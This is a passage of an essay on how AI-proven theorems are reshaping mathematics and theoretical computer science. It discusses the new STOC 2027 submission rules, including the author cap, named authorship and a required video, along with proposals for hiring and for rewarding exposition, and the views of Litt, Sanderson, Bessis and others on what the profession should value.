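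The example does show a need, but mainly for people who understand reactors. Nobody's safety depends on understanding a chain of theta lifts. Sahai answers that mathematicians could act as a "deployable intellectual reserve", applying their skill with unfamiliar ideas far outside their usual subjects. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that a number theorist would learn reactor physics faster than an engineer would learn the necessary mathematics. He also argues that there is a limit to how much one person can absorb, even with AI's help. That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether the world needs more mathematicians or fewer.

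Henry Cohn, whose work on sphere packing OpenAI's model had built on, argues more directly that understanding is useful. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), he writes that history has shown understanding and utility to be "inseparable", because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know and may get a correct answer to the wrong question.

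The Riemann hypothesis is an awkward example for Cohn because mathematicians used it for more than a century, in hundreds of results, without knowing whether it was true, let alone why. He could partly reply that they understood the surrounding theory well enough to see what would follow from it. His argument is strongest when an engineer describes a problem badly and needs someone to notice, and it would weaken if AI became good at noticing too.

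Braverman tries not to rest his argument on what AI cannot do. Writing after the Riemann proof, he argues that deciding which mathematics matters has always been part of a mathematician's job. While proofs were scarce, mathematicians could rely on a familiar list of hard problems to guide much of that choice. He argues that they must now choose more openly, and should not be embarrassed if outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts. He says nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value the same day. AI can help people explore their options, but it cannot decide what matters to them, because people are "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased".

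He is right that no improvement in AI could make this choice wrong in the way a calculation is wrong. But his comparison with alchemy is less comforting than he intends, because the people who mined gold would lose their jobs even though the appraisers would keep theirs. Most mathematicians built their careers by proving theorems, and a society can value understanding without paying thousands of professionals to pursue it.

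Braverman also gives a practical reason to pay them. If machines do most intellectual work, people cannot govern those machines while accepting every output on trust. He wants mathematically trained people throughout government, industry and daily life, so that many people have a chance to notice a problem. This need is real, and unlike Sahai's power station, it does not require a mathematician to master each new invention. But it supports teaching many people mathematics more than it supports research on the zeta function, unless good teaching depends on that research.

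AI may also take over much of the explaining. Bryce Kerr already asks it about the ideas in AI proofs and returns to it when he gets stuck, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from three AI systems. If the next models can explain the main inequality as well as a patient colleague, mathematicians will be needed less as interpreters. People who want to understand the proof will still have to spend time thinking about it, just as a student with an excellent teacher does. Whether society should support them will then depend on how much it values having people who understand the proof. Braverman points out that the whole academic mathematics research community in the United States numbers only about 8,000.

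## The STOC 2027 rules and what a profession rewards

Braverman wants mathematicians to decide more openly which work they value. In the autumn of 2026, the organisers of STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, had to do some of this to choose which papers to accept. STOC is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, whose researchers prove theorems about what computers can do and how quickly. Several of OpenAI's ten August results were in this field. Theorists usually publish at conferences before journals, so a STOC paper can help a young theorist's career as much as a paper in a top journal helps a mathematician's.

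### Five papers each, and a video

After long debate, the 99-member programme committee for the 2027 meeting in Atlanta adopted five new rules as experiments. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone cares about it. The committee expected more submissions than it could properly discuss. Theorists usually hold back work that is not good enough for STOC, but newcomers who do not know its standards might submit it. The committee also worried that people who attend to learn from one another would get little from a speaker who could not answer basic questions.

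Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and authors must put their names on their papers. The previous edition used double-blind reviewing, according to STOC's *General Information*, so authors had to leave their names out. The committee now wants authors to take responsibility for their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers who have no conflict of interest. The organisers also post every submission publicly, which discourages people from rushing in unfinished drafts and lets reviewers give a paper to a chatbot without breaking confidentiality.

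The STOC 2027 call for papers allows everyone, including reviewers, to use AI as long as they disclose any use beyond minor copy-editing. It also requires every listed author to be human, so OpenAI could not have submitted its August paper with itself as the only author.

The video is the most unusual requirement. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Only the committee and reviewers see the video, and they ignore its production quality. They do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the mathematics. A paper with no video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

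### What 1,665 submissions can show

STOC 2025 and STOC 2026 each received about 800 submissions. The committee thought it reasonable to expect between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. By 3 November, just after the deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers. If each paper needs three reviews, that is about 50 reviews per committee member, compared with 24 for 800 papers, though outside reviewers share the work. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

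The committee was therefore right to prepare for many more papers, but the total doesn't show how many of them AI wrote. It includes papers by people who used AI for everything, people who used it to fix their grammar and people who avoided it. Some people may have hurried to publish because they feared AI would solve their problem first, which would raise the total even if they did all the work without AI.

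AI may have helped good researchers finish more good papers, so the papers were not necessarily worse, either. Authors will not hear until 1 February which ones the committee has accepted.

The doubling also doesn't mean the rules failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than five, and the list omits anyone who stayed away to avoid recording a talk. The list also dates from two weeks before the videos were due, so the committee may have ended up with fewer papers to judge. The submissions are public, so someone could count how many disclose substantial use of AI. That count would be more informative than the total, though it would miss authors who hide their use.

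### Getting round the rules

A group that wants to submit dozens of AI papers can divide them among its members. Ten people, for example, could submit 50 single-author papers. They would have to record 50 talks, but AI can write the scripts. The author only has to read each script aloud convincingly for 25 minutes, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is needed. Watching all 1,665 videos would take nearly 700 hours, so reviewers will probably skip many of them unless they already suspect a problem.

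The video rule still has merit, because an author who wants to convince an expert will probably learn a good deal of the proof while preparing, which is part of what the committee wanted. The rule works best against people who have not read their own papers. It is harder on honest authors who are nervous or speak in a second language, although anyone can ask the committee's chair for an exception. Printing authors' names also has a drawback, since a reviewer may be more forgiving of a famous author than of a student with no reputation.

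These rules require a person to take responsibility for each paper, as OpenAI's critics had wanted. But they don't help a student whose problem a model solved a week before the deadline. Posting a submission gives its author a public date to cite if someone later reuses the idea without credit, though it also lets anyone give the paper to a model the same day and ask for the next result.

FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is considering changes of its own. After a lively discussion at its business meeting on 9 November, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asked theorists which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority. The options are selecting and archiving the best papers, spreading results, encouraging informal exchange and introducing young researchers to the field. If FOCS dropped the first goal and kept only the others, people would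 have much less reason to submit papers they don't understand. However, hiring committees that rely on conference acceptances would have to find another way to compare candidates.

### Three papers and a blackboard

A group of theory faculty has already suggested a hiring rule, and Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, thinks departments "could do worse" than follow it. A hiring committee would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, which the candidate would choose. It would also test the candidate's understanding of these works more carefully than usual, for example with a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and the audience can interrupt.

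Fortnow says the trouble began before AI. He repeats a saying he heard from a colleague, "Deans can't read but they can count." When he chaired a department, he had each candidate upload a single paper, and he isn't sure that every paper was read. Other evidence about candidates is getting worse. Once committees start to judge candidates by their AI disclosures, candidates will word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters in computer science were already hard to interpret, because people write the most positive letter they can without lying, and now AI seems to write many of them.

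The limit of three removes the reward for sheer numbers, but a candidate can still gain by producing many papers and choosing the best. Suppose the quality of each paper is a random score between 0 and 100. Candidates who write three papers and submit them all will average 50, while those who have AI write 30 and submit the best three will average about 94. The chalk talk is therefore necessary too, because it requires a candidate with 30 papers to understand three of them properly. Someone who spent years on three papers probably understands them already.

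A candidate can also rehearse for months with an AI that asks likely questions. If the candidate comes to understand the material this way, the department is right to give credit for that understanding. But it still doesn't know whether the candidate can find a proof or choose a problem worth solving, so it would have to ask about something the candidate had not prepared. Fortnow suggests that an AI could do some of this interviewing, though he suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.

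The cut-off date helps people who already had papers. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 can show a full list of papers from a time when people could learn more about an author from a theorem, which a student starting now will never be able to do. A single department would also struggle to change much alone, because a candidate who applies for 40 jobs will keep turning out papers if 30 of the departments still count them.

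### Paid to be first

Fortnow asks why it took AI to make his field put quality above quantity. Zibrowius's explanation for mathematicians, in *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), is that they never valued understanding as much as they like to think. Zibrowius, a professor in Düsseldorf, calls the old days of shared understanding and beauty a "feel-good fairy-tale". A mathematician can get a job by being the first to finish a proof, whereas explaining one may bring applause. He asks readers when they last wrote a grant proposal that promised to make an existing proof easier to follow.

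An eminent mathematician told Zibrowius over lunch about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction that had come from an AI model. The mathematician felt the paper had to come out at once because anyone who asked the model the same question would get the same answer. Another time, a speaker privately admitted that the talk they had just given was utterly incomprehensible, and that they had always wanted to give one like it. Zibrowius grants that this was an extreme case, but he also remembers a 2012 panel at Stanford where a young audience member asked how mathematics could become more like music, which values performers as much as composers. He thinks companies that rush to solve open problems "are playing to our rules", and that mathematicians are disgusted because they recognise their own behaviour.

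He is right about jobs and grants, but mathematicians can still be sincere when they say they value understanding, because theorems were for a long time a fairly good proxy for it. The companies also followed only some of the rules. Mathematicians expect an author to cite earlier work and answer questions about a proof, and OpenAI had trouble with both in August. Zibrowius quotes the Leiden Declaration's principle that specific authors should get credit for their results, and takes it to mean that only being first matters. But the same sentence also makes those authors responsible for the correctness of their results, and elsewhere the declaration treats understanding as a value.

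Bessis had described the same system of rewards in April. He distinguishes official mathematics, in which people derive theorems from axioms, from a secret mathematics of intuition that professionals depend on but rarely discuss. He says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit, "expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

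These rules miss work like Theorem 0.5, which Bessis ranks as his second-best result. It appears in the preprint he set aside and never submitted to a journal. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem was easy to state and the proof took only a few pages, so a committee that looked only for difficult proofs would have found little to reward. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and inventing a setting in which it was easy to express. Other mathematicians have cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book adopted its language and filled in much of the background he had left out.

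Bessis calls this system a "theorem economy", and theorems did work rather like money. They were hard to get and easy to recognise, and people could exchange them for jobs. A theorem that an AI model proves is as true as any other, but if anyone can obtain one for a few dollars, others can infer very little about a person from their having one. Bessis thinks the best part of his work was never the proofs, so part of him feels vindicated, but another part is sad about a way of life that may disappear. He also worries that the public's mistaken picture of mathematics now threatens the subject's existence.

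### How mathematics could stall

In August 2026, Daniel Litt spoke at a meeting at OpenAI on the future of mathematics, where the participants agreed to assume that AI would become much better at mathematics than people. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes how progress could stall even then if the profession keeps rewarding theorems. Litt does not offer this as a prediction, and he expects mathematicians to find a way to adapt.

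The story begins with real events in 2026. The number of papers rises sharply, especially in combinatorics, and some contain striking results. People ask and answer fewer questions on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians help one another. Different groups keep solving the same problems. Three groups produce very similar proofs of a conjecture about sums of random numbers almost simultaneously, and two say that AI found theirs. When Anthropic's model finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about which polynomial formulas can be reversed, an OpenAI model reproduces it. Litt thinks the main value of much of this work to mathematics is in showing that existing models can solve the problems.

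In 2027 universities still reward papers and solved conjectures, so the best career strategy is to play what Litt calls "the slot machine for conjectures". In OpenAI's October release, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. At that rate, someone who tried 50 conjectures with the same model could expect about three solutions, which is as many recent works as the hiring proposal would consider. A model can also choose the conjectures and read the proofs. Someone who leaves that work to it gains no expertise, and hardly anyone else reads the papers.

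Talking about unfinished work also becomes risky. Models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and some AI results complete the last step of a problem after other people have done the deep work. Several colleagues had already told Litt that, for this reason, they would no longer discuss work in progress.

In 2028, AI makes formal proofs easy to produce, and people use them to find and repair many errors in the literature. But a formal proof can differ from the written one in ways that readers do not notice. Mathematicians can then trust that a theorem is true, but they cannot trust the ideas in the paper, which they would need for their own work.

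From 2029, models also build theories and pose conjectures. Mathematicians use them rather like scientists running a laboratory, directing computing power to questions that interest them. The profession still rewards papers. Litt asks who is engaging with all this work and how anyone is training the next generation.

Parts of the story came true early. Some respondents to the early-career survey were already keeping their ideas to themselves, and AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups in the autumn of 2026. The decline of MathOverflow is harder to interpret. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot is no worse off, but other people can't find that answer later, and experts don't see what people are confused about.

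The stall in progress is the least certain part of the story. If models can build theories, they could use one another's results, and mathematics would continue even as people understood less and less of it. In his later essay, Litt expects human understanding to stall in this future but says only that progress possibly would. Human understanding is also safer than the story suggests, at least for results as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, which drew hundreds of people to Thorne's lecture. But the profession's usual rewards did little to encourage them to attend, so the problem Litt describes remains for the thousands of theorems that few people are curious about.

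### Credit for explanations

Sanderson's proposal to give academic credit for explanations might draw people to lesser-known theorems. By a "motivated explanation", Sanderson does not mean a popular video like his own, and it could require deep expertise to follow. It should answer the question "how would you think of that?", and he contrasts it with a proof in several ways:

| | Proof | Motivated explanation |
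|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Usually come first | Come after the problem that makes them necessary |
| False statements | Never allowed | Often useful at the start, if the explanation then corrects them |
| Aim | To show why a theorem is true | Also to show why it is the right theorem to ask about and how people use it |

An explanation of the four-colour theorem, for example, could begin with Kempe's colour swaps and show how they fail for pentagons. A reader who has seen this failure knows why Appel and Haken turned to larger clusters of countries. If a proof instead begins by defining an unavoidable set, the reader has to guess the reason.

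Mathematicians already admire such work, but they reward it little. Sanderson's best example is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce more than two dozen fields of research. Gowers, who edited it, has said it took about half his working time for around five years. He thinks he probably would not have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. Sanderson thinks it is a shame that anyone needs one to feel justified in spending time this way.

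He admits that his line of work gives him an obvious bias, though he works outside universities and doesn't need academic credit. He also concedes that people will disagree about which explanations are good, and that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He tests an explanation by asking, for every new idea, whether the reader can tell where it came from.

The proposal is easy to game because a language model can invent a plausible story of false starts and corrections for almost any proof. The story wouldn't even be dishonest if it were presented as discovery fiction, a genre Sanderson likes that doesn't claim to describe how anyone really found the idea. A candidate could produce dozens of these stories, and people would have to read them one at a time, whereas Lean can check a thousand proofs overnight. It might be better to reward explanations that others have learned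 from, for example in a seminar or a graduate course, though it would take years to identify them.

It doesn't matter to readers who writes an explanation if they understand the mathematics afterwards. But if the best explanations come from a model, a hiring committee will learn no more about a candidate from an explanation than it now does from a theorem. The proposal would most help people like Bessis, who had good ideas that didn't count under the old rules. It would do little for someone who loved solving problems, or for the many early-career researchers who did not want to spend their careers digesting proofs.

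### Rewards that outlast the next model

Litt's "A beginning for mathematics" warns against choosing what to reward by looking at what AI still does badly. Litt says models are arguably worse than people at exposition, asking questions and building theories for now, but he thinks it is unwise to reward those skills for that reason, because models improve much faster than universities change. If a department took five years to agree on how to reward exposition, models might have mastered it by then.

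This weakens Sanderson's proposal if its aim is to find a task that machines cannot do. But he makes it mainly because he thinks explanations serve the real purpose of mathematics, and they would still do so if AI wrote them well. His disagreement with Litt is over what a university should pay for. Sanderson wants to give credit for writing that leads to understanding, whereas Litt starts from the people who understand.

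Litt thinks institutions should aim to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. Proving theorems is only how the profession has measured these goals. If theorems were the goal, he points out, a computer or a monkey could reach it by applying the rules of logic to the axioms for ever, without understanding what anything meant. He then imagines a clever monkey with good taste in problems and a gift for exposition. It could answer our deepest questions and pose better ones, but people would still have to work to understand the answers.

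Since existing AI systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars, Litt thinks it absurd to expect anything like the present system of journals, peer review and gatekeeping to survive. He admits that he too has written as though the aim were to save it. He would rather preserve learning seminars, chance conversations that lead to ideas, and students who knock on a professor's door to talk about mathematics. On this view, ten people who spend a term working through an AI proof have done something worthwhile even if none publishes anything. He also wants a plan that would work however AI companies behave, because he thinks the basic problem is the technology.

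It's harder to fake understanding in a weekly seminar than in a recorded talk, because the other people in the room ask questions and remember what you said last week. A university could still spoil the seminar by counting attendance, since people would then turn up with notes written by a model. Committees would also struggle to compare candidates whose main achievement was understanding something, so they would probably return to chalk talks and personal recommendations, which favour people who already know the right professors.

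Litt's approach addresses the fear that nobody will understand mathematics, but it does less to address the fear of losing one's own problem. A seminar on an AI proof does nothing for Duminil-Copin, who had hoped that people would solve the problems he had spent his career talking about, and it does not give Miller a citation. The approach also depends on universities being willing to pay for understanding that produces no papers, which they have little practice doing.

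Canonne (2026) argues in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, a blog post for senior theorists, that the field must quickly work out why society pays for it. The reason might be to create knowledge, spread it, train students or solve practical problems, and each would justify different rewards. If the purpose is simply to create knowledge, a theorem from a model is worth as much as one from a person, but a department that exists to train students should care more about who can teach. Canonne thinks senior researchers, who have secure jobs, owe it to younger ones to come up with a plan.

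Younger researchers have to make decisions before the community has worked out what to do. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic, a recent graduate in theoretical computer science, expects the community to do so within a few years, but thinks the time until then may be "quite tumultuous". Siddevic decided not to look for a postdoc, partly because of a worry about the academic paper losing its value "as a unit of currency".
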